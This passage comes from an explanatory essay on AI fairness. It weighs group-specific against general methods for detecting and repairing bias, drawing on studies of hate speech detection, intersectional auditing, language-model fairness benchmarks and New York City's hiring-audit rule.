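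Political changes can also weaken a standard that applies to every group. Title VII's disparate impact rule protects men as well as women, and white people as well as Black people, yet the government stopped enforcing it in the name of equal treatment. Group-specific guidance was no safer, since the EEOC's advice covering disabled applicants was deleted. The right to sue has given more lasting protection so far, though it does little for applicants who don't know that software rejected them.

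## Experiments comparing tailored and general methods

Researchers can test whether one piece of software can serve every group equally well, though whether everyone deserves the same standard is a question for courts and voters. Few studies apply a tailored method and a general one to the same data, so it matters what each study compared.

### Detecting hate speech

Hate speech seems a promising case for tailoring, because much of it relies on code words and old accusations that outsiders may not recognise. One example is the "echo", a set of triple brackets that antisemites put around names. In *A Group-Specific Approach to NLP for Hate Speech Detection*, Halevy (2023) tested whether a program detects antisemitism better when given some history.

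Halevy compiled 618 entries on antisemitic events, people, publications and slurs from four Wikipedia articles. Whenever a tweet contained a name or phrase from these entries, a script added the matching description to the tweet. Halevy then trained two kinds of classifier, with and without the added text, on 4,630 tweets, 380 of them antisemitic. The classifiers were logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on a large amount of English text. Each ran five times.

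The results use the F1 score, which combines the share of antisemitic tweets that a classifier finds with the share of the tweets it flags that are antisemitic. A perfect score is 1.

| Average F1 score | Without added history | With added history |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.321 | 0.336 |
| DistilBERT | 0.680 | 0.657 |

Halevy reports improvements of 6% to 20% in the introduction, but that range covers only the successful runs. Three of the five runs with logistic regression improved by 7% to 20%, and the other two got worse. With DistilBERT, one run improved by 7%, one hardly changed and three got worse.

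These differences are small in practice. Each test set contained about 76 antisemitic tweets. With the added history, logistic regression found about one more of them on average, and DistilBERT found about two fewer. Switching from logistic regression to DistilBERT, an improvement unrelated to Jewish history, increased the number found by nearly 29.

Halevy acknowledges that the data are too limited for strong statistical conclusions, and gives nine examples of tweets that the classifiers caught only with the added history. For eight of them, however, the script had found no history to add. The classifiers may still have learned something useful from other tweets during training, but the examples don't show that a historical fact revealed what a tweet meant.

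The experiment tests whether knowledge of a group makes a detector more effective, and finds no clear benefit. Both versions were trained on the same antisemitic tweets, so the experiment does not compare an antisemitism detector with a general one.

Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, studied how well hate speech detectors transfer from one target group to another. They combined four datasets and built a separate collection of posts for each of ten targets, including women, Jews, Asian people and Christians. They trained DistilBERT on each collection and tested it on all ten. F1 scores were often above 0.7 when the detector had trained on hate speech against the group it was tested on, and below 0.4 when it had not.

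Differences in vocabulary help explain why. "Oven" and "gas" are typical of posts attacking Jews, "bathroom" of posts attacking LGBTQ+ people, and "terrorist" of posts attacking Muslims and Arabs. A detector trained on only one of these collections is unlikely to learn that words typical of another can signal an attack.

The demographic axis made more difference than the group's power. Detectors transferred better between groups on the same axis, and did particularly badly when trained on hate speech about race or religion and tested on hate speech about gender. They lost less accuracy when trained on marginalised groups and tested on dominant ones, such as men and white people. Some theorists argue that hate speech against powerful groups is fundamentally different, so Yoder and colleagues also tried removing such posts from seven datasets. Detection improved significantly in two of them,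 but it also improved in two when they instead removed posts about equally common groups that were not dominant. Hatred of a marginalised group may still do more damage, which a classifier that uses only a post's text cannot measure.

The collections ranged from 1,816 training posts about Christians to 27,960 about women. Yoder and colleagues doubt that size had much influence, since groups with large and small collections sometimes gave similar results.

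These two studies of hate speech don't show that group-specific approaches perform better than generic ones, although Wang cites them as evidence for that claim. Yoder and colleagues show that a detector for one group is a poor substitute for a detector for another. A general detector would learn from posts about every group, and might do as well on each as a group-specific detector. A better test would be to train one detector on all ten collections and compare it with the ten group-specific detectors.

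General detectors work less well for some groups. *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that on one large dataset, accuracy was 37% lower for hate speech against Black women, of which there were few labelled examples, and 12% lower for hate speech against immigrants, which has a distinct style.

Shah and colleagues proposed a general remedy, a detector that first works out whether each word has a hateful sense in its context and then uses those senses to judge the post. On two datasets, this cut the variance in accuracy between groups by at least 30%. Performance rose by 4% for the average group and by 13% for the worst-served one. They compared the new detector with ordinary ones but not with tailored ones, so a tailored detector might have done even better. The study does show that a general method can help the groups that general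 detectors serve poorly, although finding the problem required knowing which posts were about Black women.

### Repairing one gap and widening another

A method that reduces unfairness for one group may harm another. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested 11 general methods for reducing unfairness on five datasets on income, reoffending, loan defaults and health care use. Each dataset records sex and either race or age. They used each method to reduce the gap between groups on one attribute, then measured the gap on the other. They did this with four types of model and three fairness measures, and repeated everything 20 times.

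The gap on the other axis widened in 57.5% of cases on average, and in 88.3% with the worst method. One of the methods, reject option classification, shows how this can happen. It looks for people whose predictions are close to the threshold, then gives good outcomes to those in the disadvantaged group and bad outcomes to those in the advantaged group. Suppose a college uses it to close the gap between men and women. White women and non-white men are each disadvantaged on one axis only, so many of them are close to the threshold. In these invented figures, the method admits 20 more white women and rejects 20 non-white men whom the college would otherwise have admitted:

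| | Admitted before | Admitted after |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| White women | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Non-white men | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Non-white women | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Gap between men and women | 20 points | 0 points |
| Gap between white and non-white applicants | 20 points | 40 points |

The college now admits men and women at equal rates, but the racial gap has doubled. Non-white women, who had the lowest admission rate to begin with, do not benefit.

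If a method had no real effect on the other axis, chance alone would still widen the gap there slightly about half of the time, so the 57.5% figure is less bad than it sounds. The share of cases in which the gap widened by a large and statistically significant amount is more informative. It was 29.1% overall, but ranged from 1.7% with one method to 69.2% with another, so the choice of method matters.

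Side effects were less common in datasets where the same people tended to be advantaged on both axes. This makes sense, because helping one group then also helps the other. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from ten combinations of dataset and axis, and the overlap between the axes was slight in all of them. The results for the dataset with the most side effects, which is about credit, are also hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues list defaulting on a payment as its "favorable" outcome.

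Some of the methods work much better when they deal with both axes at once. Chen and colleagues measured the largest gap between any two of the four subgroups, which in the college example is 40 points both before and after the repair. Reweighting, which makes some combinations of group and outcome count for more during training, narrowed this gap in 90% of cases. Two other methods narrowed it in 93.3% and 98.3% of cases, but reject option classification did so in only 6.7%. Dealing with two axes reduced accuracy only slightly more than dealing with one, by an average of 2.4% compared with 2.1%, but the loss in F1 score roughly doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%.

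This is evidence about repair, but all 11 methods are general, so it does not show whether tailored methods would do better. Like the SAT figures, it suggests a risk in concentrating on one group.

### Repairing the cause of a gap

A performance gap between two groups may have a cause that has little to do with either group. A program that diagnosed disease from chest X-rays worked better for one sex than for the other. Researchers tried balancing the training data by sex and altering the parts of the images that differ between men and women, but the gap remained. Later analysis showed that the program was treating visible chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays. When researchers balanced the test images by equipment, the program did equally well for both sexes.

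Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, recreated this situation in four datasets they could control: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of celebrities and online comments. In the X-ray version, the program had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the misleading clue was a pacemaker. The clue pointed to the right answer for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other in the training data, but was useless in the test data.

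Suppose there are 1,000 training images of each sex. The clue works for 950 images of one sex and 800 of the other, or 1,750 in total, and fails for the other 250. Balancing the data by sex changes nothing, because there are already 1,000 images of each. Counting each of the 250 exceptions seven times would make the clue wrong as often as it is right, so the program would have to learn what fluid looks like.

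Alloula and colleagues applied four standard repair methods and varied how they divided the data into groups. The table gives average results for the two reweighting methods. "Affected groups" are the groups that the gap appears between, such as men and women in the X-rays.

| Groups used for the repair | Accuracy for the worse-served group | Gap between affected groups |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
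| Affected groups | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Clue and right answer | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Clue, right answer and affected groups | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Repairing by the affected groups helped about as little as repairing by random groups. Repairing by the clue halved the gap, and adding the affected groups to the clue reduced it further. The clue labels didn't have to be perfect. When Alloula and colleagues scrambled up to half of them, accuracy for the worse-served group was still 74.1%.

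The averages for the gap depend mostly on one dataset. Before repair, the gap was 19 points for the digits, which Alloula and colleagues had coloured red or green, but 5 points for the X-rays and less than 1 point for the photographs and comments. The effect on overall performance was more consistent. Repair based on the affected groups worsened overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments.

This is good evidence that identifying the cause of a gap can lead to a better repair. Once the cause was known, general methods were enough to repair the gap. But the useful knowledge was about pacemakers, drains and wires. A researcher who knew the history of sexism in medicine might have asked why women's X-rays look different, but so might a radiographer. Alloula and colleagues knew the cause because they had introduced it themselves. In practice, somebody has to find it, and hospitals may not record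 which patients have a drain.

*Change is Hard* (2023) supports the idea that a repair has to fit the problem. In its tests of over 10,000 models, the leading methods helped with some problems and not others. Rebalancing the last stage of a model helped when the model relied on a misleading clue or when one outcome was rare. Rebalancing either the last stage or the earlier stages did not help when the test data included groups that were missing from the training data. These problems are statistical categories, and a gap by race or by sex could belong to any of them, so knowing only that a gap is by race or by sex would not tell a developer which method to choose.

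When a general method does fit the problem, it can achieve a lot. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) compares ordinary training with three general repair methods on six datasets, and all three raised accuracy for the worst-served group on every dataset. Average accuracy fell each time:

| | Worst-served group, ordinary training | Worst-served group, best repair | Change in average accuracy |
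|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of celebrities | 47.2% | 83.1% | −2.8 points |
| Online comments | 57.3% | 71.4% | −2.3 points |
| Income records | 71.2% | 79.3% | −1.7 points |

These are large gains from methods that use no knowledge of anyone's history. However, the paper reports using ResNet-50, a network for analysing images, on all six datasets, which is puzzling because one consists of text and another is a table of incomes. It also doesn't test any tailored method, so the results show how much general methods can achieve but not whether tailored ones could achieve more.

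After choosing an axis, a researcher must still decide how finely to divide it. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) trained five fairness algorithms on California census data to test whether to treat Asian and Pacific Islander people as one group or as several, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Japanese people. The best choice depended on the algorithm, in ways that were hard to predict. They recommend using knowledge of the groups to suggest divisions and experiments to choose between them. They also advise checking the results for every group identified in the data, whichever division the algorithm is trained on.

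### Stereotypes applied to the wrong group

A general method can also fail at measuring bias, not only at reducing it. Wang describes a well-known benchmark for language models that starts from 16 real stereotypes, including "Women should not be in the STEM fields" and "Asians are bad at driving". To get more test sentences, its developers applied every stereotype to every group. This produced sentences such as "Asians should not be in the STEM fields", which is close to the opposite of the usual stereotype.

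The problem affects the scores as well as the sentences. Suppose a benchmark applies 16 stereotypes to 20 groups, which gives 320 sentences, but each stereotype is really about two of the groups. Then only 32 of the sentences express a real stereotype. A model that agrees with exactly those 32 is as prejudiced as society, but it gets the same 10% score as a model that agrees with 32 sentences at random. A developer who removed all the real prejudice from a model but left a little random agreement might see almost no improvement in its score.

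Wang also gives the opposite case, in which the same description harms one group but not another. Calling Asian people good at mathematics repeats a stereotype that can hurt them, while calling women good at mathematics does not.

In defence of the benchmark, a model shouldn't agree that Asians ought to stay out of science, whether or not that is a common stereotype. Testing every combination could also reveal a new prejudice nobody thought to look for. This would be a good reason to report results for the real stereotypes and the other sentences separately.

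A tailored alternative is to write the test for one group. Halevy proposes 14 stereotypes to check for in a language model, including the beliefs that Jewish people control the media and that they are more loyal to Israel than to their own countries. Others are that all Jewish people are white and, among those that sound like compliments, that they are good with money. Most of these stereotypes would be hard to find by swapping group names into sentences about women. Such a list should be better at finding harms, but neither Wang nor Halevy ran a general and a tailored benchmark on the same models to see what each missed.

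One test can work well for several kinds of discrimination if its question makes sense for each group, as it did in the study of language models that favoured women and Black job candidates but not disabled ones. The remedy still has to differ, because raising the scores of all three groups would help disabled candidates but increase the models' existing preference for the other two.

### When a model should treat groups differently

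Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward models for treating every group alike. They argue that a model should also be able to recognise when a difference between groups matters. In one of their questions, a clothing store doesn't let employees wear anything on their heads, and the model has to choose which item the store could refuse to let a job applicant wear: a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The correct answer is the cap, because US employers have to make reasonable accommodations for religious practice.

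They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the right answer treats two groups differently, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four sets are about facts, such as the law or which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four are about values, such as which of two remarks is more harmful.

*Difference awareness* is the share of correct answers on the questions where the groups differ. *Contextual awareness* measures whether the model distinguishes between groups only when it should. Suppose a model gives these answers (the figures are invented):

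| | Picks the right group | Picks a wrong group | Answers "no difference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions where groups differ | 600 | 100 | 300 |
| 1,000 questions where they do not | – | 200 | 800 |

Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 60%. Its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 75%. A model that always answered "no difference" would have a difference awareness of zero but could get a perfect score on many older benchmarks.

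Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on popular fairness tests but rarely more than 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Prompts that told models to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. A model that correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might switch to "neither" after such a prompt. The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could claim asylum, perhaps because the prompts discouraged models from turning both groups away.

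The drop isn't surprising, because one of the prompts told the model that it was illegal to consider any protected characteristic. That instruction may suit a model that screens loan applications, but it is wrong for one that answers questions about employment statistics.

The questions about values are also open to dispute. In one, the model must choose whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans or white Americans as management analysts, or no extra effort for either. Somebody who thinks employers should ignore race would choose the last answer, which the benchmark would count as wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues accept that people's values may differ, and suggest that users pick the sets that suit their purpose. The factual sets are stronger evidence. They show that a model can do nearly perfectly on standard fairness tests and still get facts about particular groups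 wrong, so these tests can miss harms even when developers apply them correctly.

A general method may nevertheless fix much of the problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. They had the model first decide whether group membership should matter in the situation, then answer the question based on that decision. The prompt includes two principles of justice from the philosopher John Rawls but no facts about any group.

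The experiment covered ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna, and the four sets of questions about values. The two-step prompt gave the best difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set. One competing method had an unfair advantage because it showed the model two worked examples from the same set. It beat the two-step prompt in some cases and worked especially well with GPT-5.6 Luna.

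However, the improvement may not reflect better judgement. Difference awareness counts only the questions where groups should get different answers, so anything that makes a model more likely to distinguish between groups can raise the score. In the first step, the correct answer for half of the questions was that group membership mattered. Llama 3 8B gave that answer for at least 98.9% of the questions in every set. GPT-5.6 Luna gave it too often for affirmative action (97%) and too rarely for cultural appropriation (11%).

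Zhang and colleagues then replaced the models' first-step decisions, first with the correct ones and then with the opposite ones. For affirmative action and cultural appropriation, the correct decisions led to better answers, as one would expect. For the two sets about harmful assumptions and offensive remarks, the choice of decisions made little difference. Wang, Phan and colleagues had found a similar trade-off, in which prompts encouraging models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

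Measuring both the problem and the improvement required tailored questions. A legally trained member of Wang and Phan's team searched case law by hand to find 66 kinds of situation for the legal set. Zhang and colleagues left out the factual sets because a wrong answer there might only mean that a model lacks information. It is therefore still unclear whether their prompt would help a model that answers that the clothing store can ban the hijab.

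## The costs of tailoring, and when a general method is better

Tailored tests take a lot of work, such as searching case law by hand, whereas a general tool can be rerun on a new group with little effort. The more groups there are to test, the more work the general tool saves.

### Too many groups, too few people

Two sexes, five racial groups, two disability statuses and four age bands make 80 intersectional groups. Kong (2022) points out in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* that 30 attributes with two values each would make more than a billion groups. Most of those groups would be empty in any real dataset.

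Researchers still have good reason to look at combinations. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989 because laws against race discrimination and sex discrimination, applied separately, did not address what happened to Black women. In a study that Kong describes, commercial face-analysis programs made errors on at most 0.3% of lighter-skinned men but 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women.

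The difficulty is finding enough people. Suppose an employer selects 25% of one group and 20% of another. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people an auditor needs from each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

If one of the groups makes up 2% of applicants, the employer needs about 54,500 applicants. Comparing the small group with everybody else, instead of with a group of its own size, roughly halves that number, to more than 25,000. At least 30 of the 80 groups must each be smaller than 2% of the pool, because at most 50 can each make up 2% or more. An auditor who tests all 80 groups at the 5% level should expect about four false alarms from a perfectly fair system.

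New York City faced this problem when it began requiring yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires auditors to compare applicants by sex, by race, and by the two together. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, but they may leave out this ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. If they do, they must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate.

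A sample table in the rule shows why a ratio for a tiny group means little. In it, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gave them a ratio of 0.79, just below the 80% threshold. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), from an auditing firm, objects that the exemption leaves out groups the law is supposed to protect. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined 116 published audits and found that ratios for Pacific Islanders and Native Americans were often missing. An employer with 17 Native American women a year would need decades to collect enough data. The city allows auditors to combine data from several employers, but then readers often cannot tell how much of it came from the employer in question.

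### General algorithms for overlapping groups

A lender that approves every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else, can pass separate checks for race and sex. If the four groups are the same size, it approves half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black applicants and half of the white ones. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, use this example to argue for subgroup fairness. For every subgroup that a chosen family of rules can describe, they require

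subgroup's share of applicants × |subgroup's approval rate − overall approval rate| ≤ γ

where γ is a small limit that the user sets.

Checking every subgroup would take too long, so the method searches for the worst violation. An "auditor" program looks for a rule that predicts the lender's decisions from protected attributes alone. If the lender approves half of all applicants, any rule that is right more than half the time identifies a group that the lender approves unusually often. Here the rule "Black man or white woman" predicts every decision. A "learner" program then changes the lending model to reduce the violation, and the two steps repeat. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the search is very hard in the worst case but manageable with standard machine-learning techniques.

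The guarantee is weak for small groups because the formula multiplies each gap by the group's share of applicants. With a limit of 0.005, the approval rate can differ from the overall rate by up to 2.5 percentage points for a group that makes up 20% of applicants, and by up to 25 points for a group that makes up 2%. This weighting has a statistical purpose, since large gaps in tiny groups are often due to chance. But Wang and colleagues, who trained fairness algorithms on California census data, object that it gives the least weight to underrepresented groups, which arguably should matter most.

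Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, does something similar for scores. A score of 0.7 must mean roughly a 70% chance of success in every subgroup that a computer can efficiently identify, including subgroups that overlap. The algorithm looks for a subgroup whose scores are wrong on average, corrects them, and repeats. If only 60% of Black women with a score of 0.7 finish their degrees, it lowers their scores to 0.6, then checks whether the scores for women and for Black students are still right. With enough data, this would avoid the error in Black women's predicted grades that a single correction for all Black students can cause. (Neither method removes the conflicts between fairness measures when base rates differ.)

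A simpler option is to report the worst case. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) calculates a fairness measure for every subgroup and divides the lowest value by the highest, so 1 means equality. The paper tests this on a model that predicts who will pass the bar exam, which US law graduates take to become lawyers. Among people who passed, the model had wrongly predicted failure for 3.9% of Black women and 1.5% of white men, even though women overall seemed better off than men, with error rates of 0.6% and 1.7%.

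The error rate was lowest for Asian women, at 0.24%, and highest for Black men, at 6.5%. The ratio of these error rates is 0.04, which makes the disparity look severe, while the ratio of the corresponding accuracy rates (93.5% to 99.8%) is 0.94. The rates for each subgroup are therefore more informative than a single ratio.

### Borrowing information from similar groups

None of these methods creates more data about small groups, but statisticians can make better use of the data they have. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) studied a model that predicts which diabetes patients will soon return to hospital. Of the 5,000 patients in the test sample, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and only 6 were Hispanic women over 80.

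A selection rate based on six patients is very unreliable. Herlihy and colleagues therefore combine it with an estimate based on the rates for women, Hispanic patients, people over 80, and groups with similar medical histories. They choose how much to rely on this estimate by testing which setting best predicts data they have held back.

The estimates for small groups became much more accurate, but the margins of error shrank by at most about 20%. A 20% reduction is equivalent to having about 56% more patients, or nine Hispanic women over 80 instead of six. The results remained inconclusive for some measures, such as the share of returning patients whom the model missed. Herlihy and colleagues warn that inconclusive results do not mean the model treats the groups equally.

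Borrowing also assumes that the other groups are similar in ways that matter to the prediction. Wang and colleagues trained models on one group at a time and tested them on Black women, scoring them on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. When the models predicted income, they scored between 75 and 77 whichever group they were trained on. When they predicted who has a long commute, a model trained on Black women scored 67, and one trained on the same number of white men scored 59. Even the best mixture of data from Black men and white women seemed to miss something about Black women, although the results were noisy. A developer who wants to pool groups should therefore test whether pooling works for the specific prediction.

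### What these methods still miss

Kong argues that researchers who measure ever smaller subgroups must either keep dividing people until each group contains one person or stop at a point that critics can call arbitrary. Subgroup fairness stops at groups that are large enough to measure, and multicalibration stops at groups that a computer can identify. But a group may be too small to measure because discrimination has kept its members out.

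Kong imagines a company where Asian men who hold work visas and went to East Coast universities tend to do well, while Asian men who are US citizens and went to West Coast universities do not. A hiring algorithm learns to prefer the first group. A search for the worst-treated subgroup might find this gap, but it cannot show whether the second group is suffering discrimination or the gap is a coincidence.

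Some groups are missing from the data altogether. Kong cites the experience of Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary trans scholar, with airport body scanners. The operator has to press "male" or "female", and the scanner flags Costanza-Chock's body as suspicious either way. An auditor can't compare false alarms for nonbinary passengers with those for other passengers if the system has no nonbinary category.

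Kong also thinks equal rates are sometimes the wrong goal. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a doctoral programme in philosophy. By a 2016 estimate, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a US doctorate in the field. Admitting a third of each group means ten white men and one Black woman, which does little to change the field. Kong would consider admitting two or all three of the women.

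Kong calls the removal of statistical bias "weak" fairness. "Strong" fairness would mean using algorithms to reduce oppression, for example by using predictions of reoffending to help people out of poverty or addiction instead of keeping them in jail. This distinction is a good reason to ask what software is for before measuring its fairness. But it doesn't favour tailored measures over general ones, since a measure designed for Black women could also be used to make a harmful system look acceptable. Ovalle and colleagues, who share much of Kong's criticism, do not reject subgroup fairness outright.

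### Neglected groups

Most group-specific research is about race and gender, and very little is about disability. If every group had to wait for its own specialists, some would wait a long time. A company that already checks pay by sex can run the same check for disability in an afternoon. The result might be crude, but it could reveal a pay gap that nobody had looked for. Wang notes that whether something gets measured often depends on how easy it is to measure.

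In practice, researchers and companies often fail to extend general tools to more groups. Wang and colleagues looked at 26 popular papers that proposed fairness algorithms. Only 16 of the algorithms could handle more than two groups, and only 7 papers reported results for more than one axis. In New York, nearly all the audits that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only race and sex, the two categories the law requires, though employers could have added age or disability.

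Sometimes it doesn't make sense to extend a method from one group to another. Wang once used names to test for racial bias, and reviewers asked for the same test for disability, but there are no names typical of disabled people. A general tool can also draw attention to a group while missing its main complaint. For example, a program could be equally accurate for transgender and other users but still misgender transgender people.

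A general check that takes little effort is therefore worth running on neglected groups, as long as nobody treats a good result as proof that those groups face no problems.

### Stereotypes and local findings

Research about a group can encourage people to treat its members as alike. Suppose a college learns that motherhood often interrupts women's studies, and responds by adding points to every woman's application. This helps women who will never have children, and does nothing for a man who takes a year out to care for his father. It could also lead admissions staff to see every female applicant as a future mother, which is the kind of assumption fairness research is supposed to combat.

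General measures have a milder form of the same problem, because an average for women, like one for disabled people, can hide large differences within the group. Wang recommends interviews to discover such differences and decide which groups to measure separately. The risk is greater when an institution applies a fact about a group to every member of that group. The college could avoid this by counting late graduation as success for everyone. It would be using research on women to find the problem, without assuming anything about a particular woman.

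Knowledge of a group can also show that a category's name is misleading. In the 2000 US census, 97% of people who chose "Other" as their race also said they were Hispanic, so they had more in common than the label suggests. Wang and colleagues found that treating "Other" as its own group often gave the best predictions about employment, but not always about income.

Another objection is that findings about one country may be useless in another. Much fairness research is American. In a review that Wang cites of papers from FAccT, a leading conference, 84% of the papers examined used participants from Western countries, and 63% used only Americans. An Indian bank might learn little about caste from a detailed study of Black and white Americans, but it could use the formula for demographic parity as well as an American bank could.

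But somebody still has to tell the formula's users to look at caste. A bank that imported an American tool with its usual columns for race and sex could pass every check while discriminating by caste or religion. The right comparison also varies within a country. Native Americans and Alaska Natives make up about 3% of the US population but 22% of Alaska's. An Alaskan employer whose applicants were 3% Native would match the national figure but reach only about a seventh of the local one. The auditing firm that criticised New York's exemption suspects that some of the city's published audits used data from elsewhere.

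The objection is strongest against people who treat American findings as universal. It is a weaker reason to avoid group-specific research, since some Indian researchers study caste in India.

### Wang's rule

In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Wang would let researchers use a method designed for one axis of identity on another, provided they explain each time why it is suitable. This position is milder than the title might suggest.

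Wang also argues that context reduces the number of groups to study. When Crenshaw introduced intersectionality, the four groups of Black and white women and men were enough. One example may be enough to show that a supposedly objective program discriminates, and somebody who wants to know whether the discrimination is illegal can start with the groups that the law protects. In contrast, one benchmark for language models produced over 450,000 prompts by combining about 600 groups with 26 sentence templates and various descriptions, whether or not the combinations made sense.

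This is a practical answer to Kong's dilemma, because a choice with a stated reason is not arbitrary. But legal lists leave out groups that lawmakers have yet to protect, as Kong points out, and a researcher's idea of what is relevant may have the same gaps. Wang does not say how good a justification must be, so "we follow previous work" could become a standard one. The rule also places the burden of justification on people who share methods across groups. It would be reasonable to ask people who build a separate method for each group to explain why a shared one would not work.

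### A mathematics tutor

Wang illustrates the approach with a hypothetical chatbot that teaches introductory algebra in English. The example shows how the relevant questions can change from one axis to the next.

For gender, the main concern is that the chatbot might treat girls and boys differently. A researcher could use a standard general test for this, changing a pupil's stated gender, or the people in a word problem, and checking that the teaching stays the same.

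Testing whether a chatbot responds to the same words in the same way for girls and boys may not be sufficient. Girls tend to rate their mathematical ability lower than equally able boys do. If girls type "I'm not sure" more often, and the chatbot gives easier problems to anyone who types this, girls will get easier problems than they need, but the chatbot will still pass the test. To detect this disparity, a researcher would have to compare the difficulty of the problems given to real girls and boys of equal ability.

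Pupils of every race should also get equally good teaching, but Wang thinks culture and language may justify some differences in how they are taught. Earlier research found that word problems suited to pupils' culture and language can help them learn. A chatbot that must give identical lessons to everyone could not use this finding. But guessing a pupil's interests from their race would be stereotyping. It would be safer to ask pupils which language they speak at home and what they would like the problems to be about.

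Many users will be teenagers, so the content has to be suitable for a school. Adults also take introductory algebra, and they may resent a tutor that talks to them like children. Equal treatment is the wrong standard for age, because a measure of whether answers stay the same across ages would penalise a chatbot for adapting sensibly.

Wang thinks learning ability is probably the most important axis for this chatbot. Pupils who struggle with algebra may need smaller steps, more repetition or a different explanation, and there is a large body of educational research to draw on. A fairness researcher who started with the usual columns for race and sex could easily overlook learning ability.

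Wang suggests that sexual orientation and marital status may not be especially relevant, and would study combinations of axes only where there is a specific reason to expect a problem. This keeps the work manageable, but a quick general test of the omitted axes would still be worthwhile, because the chatbot might, for example, "correct" a word problem in which a child has two mothers.

### Deciding what to tailor

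A study can be tailored in some respects and general in others. A researcher can apply Wang's rule to one step at a time:

1. Harm. Describe the harm, then replace the group with another and see whether the description still makes sense. Lower pay for the same work passes this test, so a general definition will do. A time limit that is too short for people who use screen readers does not. Talk to members of the group first, because they may know of harms that the researcher doesn't.

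2. Group definition. Use standard categories if the law or the decision-maker uses them. Otherwise, define the group by what exposes people to the harm. For the time limit, that means people who use screen readers, and not everyone with a disability.

3. Data. Find out who assigned people to the group, whether anybody is missing, and how many members the data include. If there are only a few dozen, a comparison of rates will rarely settle anything. Interviews, or tests that change one detail of an application, may reveal more. Pool the group with others only after checking that they are similar in the relevant way.

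4. Measure. Run a general measure on every group in the data, since this is cheap, and then use knowledge of the group to decide where to look more closely. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, shows why both are useful. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a significant difference. But there were clear gender gaps in who made the shortlist for mid-salary and full-time jobs, where the lower rate was 79% and 76% of the higher one. The formula for those ratios is general, but somebody had to think of separating jobs by salary and hours.

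5. Repair. Look for the cause before choosing a remedy. If one change would remove the barrier for everybody who faces it, as when Chile stopped penalising wrong answers, prefer that to a rule for one group. Tailor the repair if a general change would leave the barrier in place or harm somebody else. In either case, measure the results for the other groups afterwards, since closing a gap on one axis can widen a gap on another.
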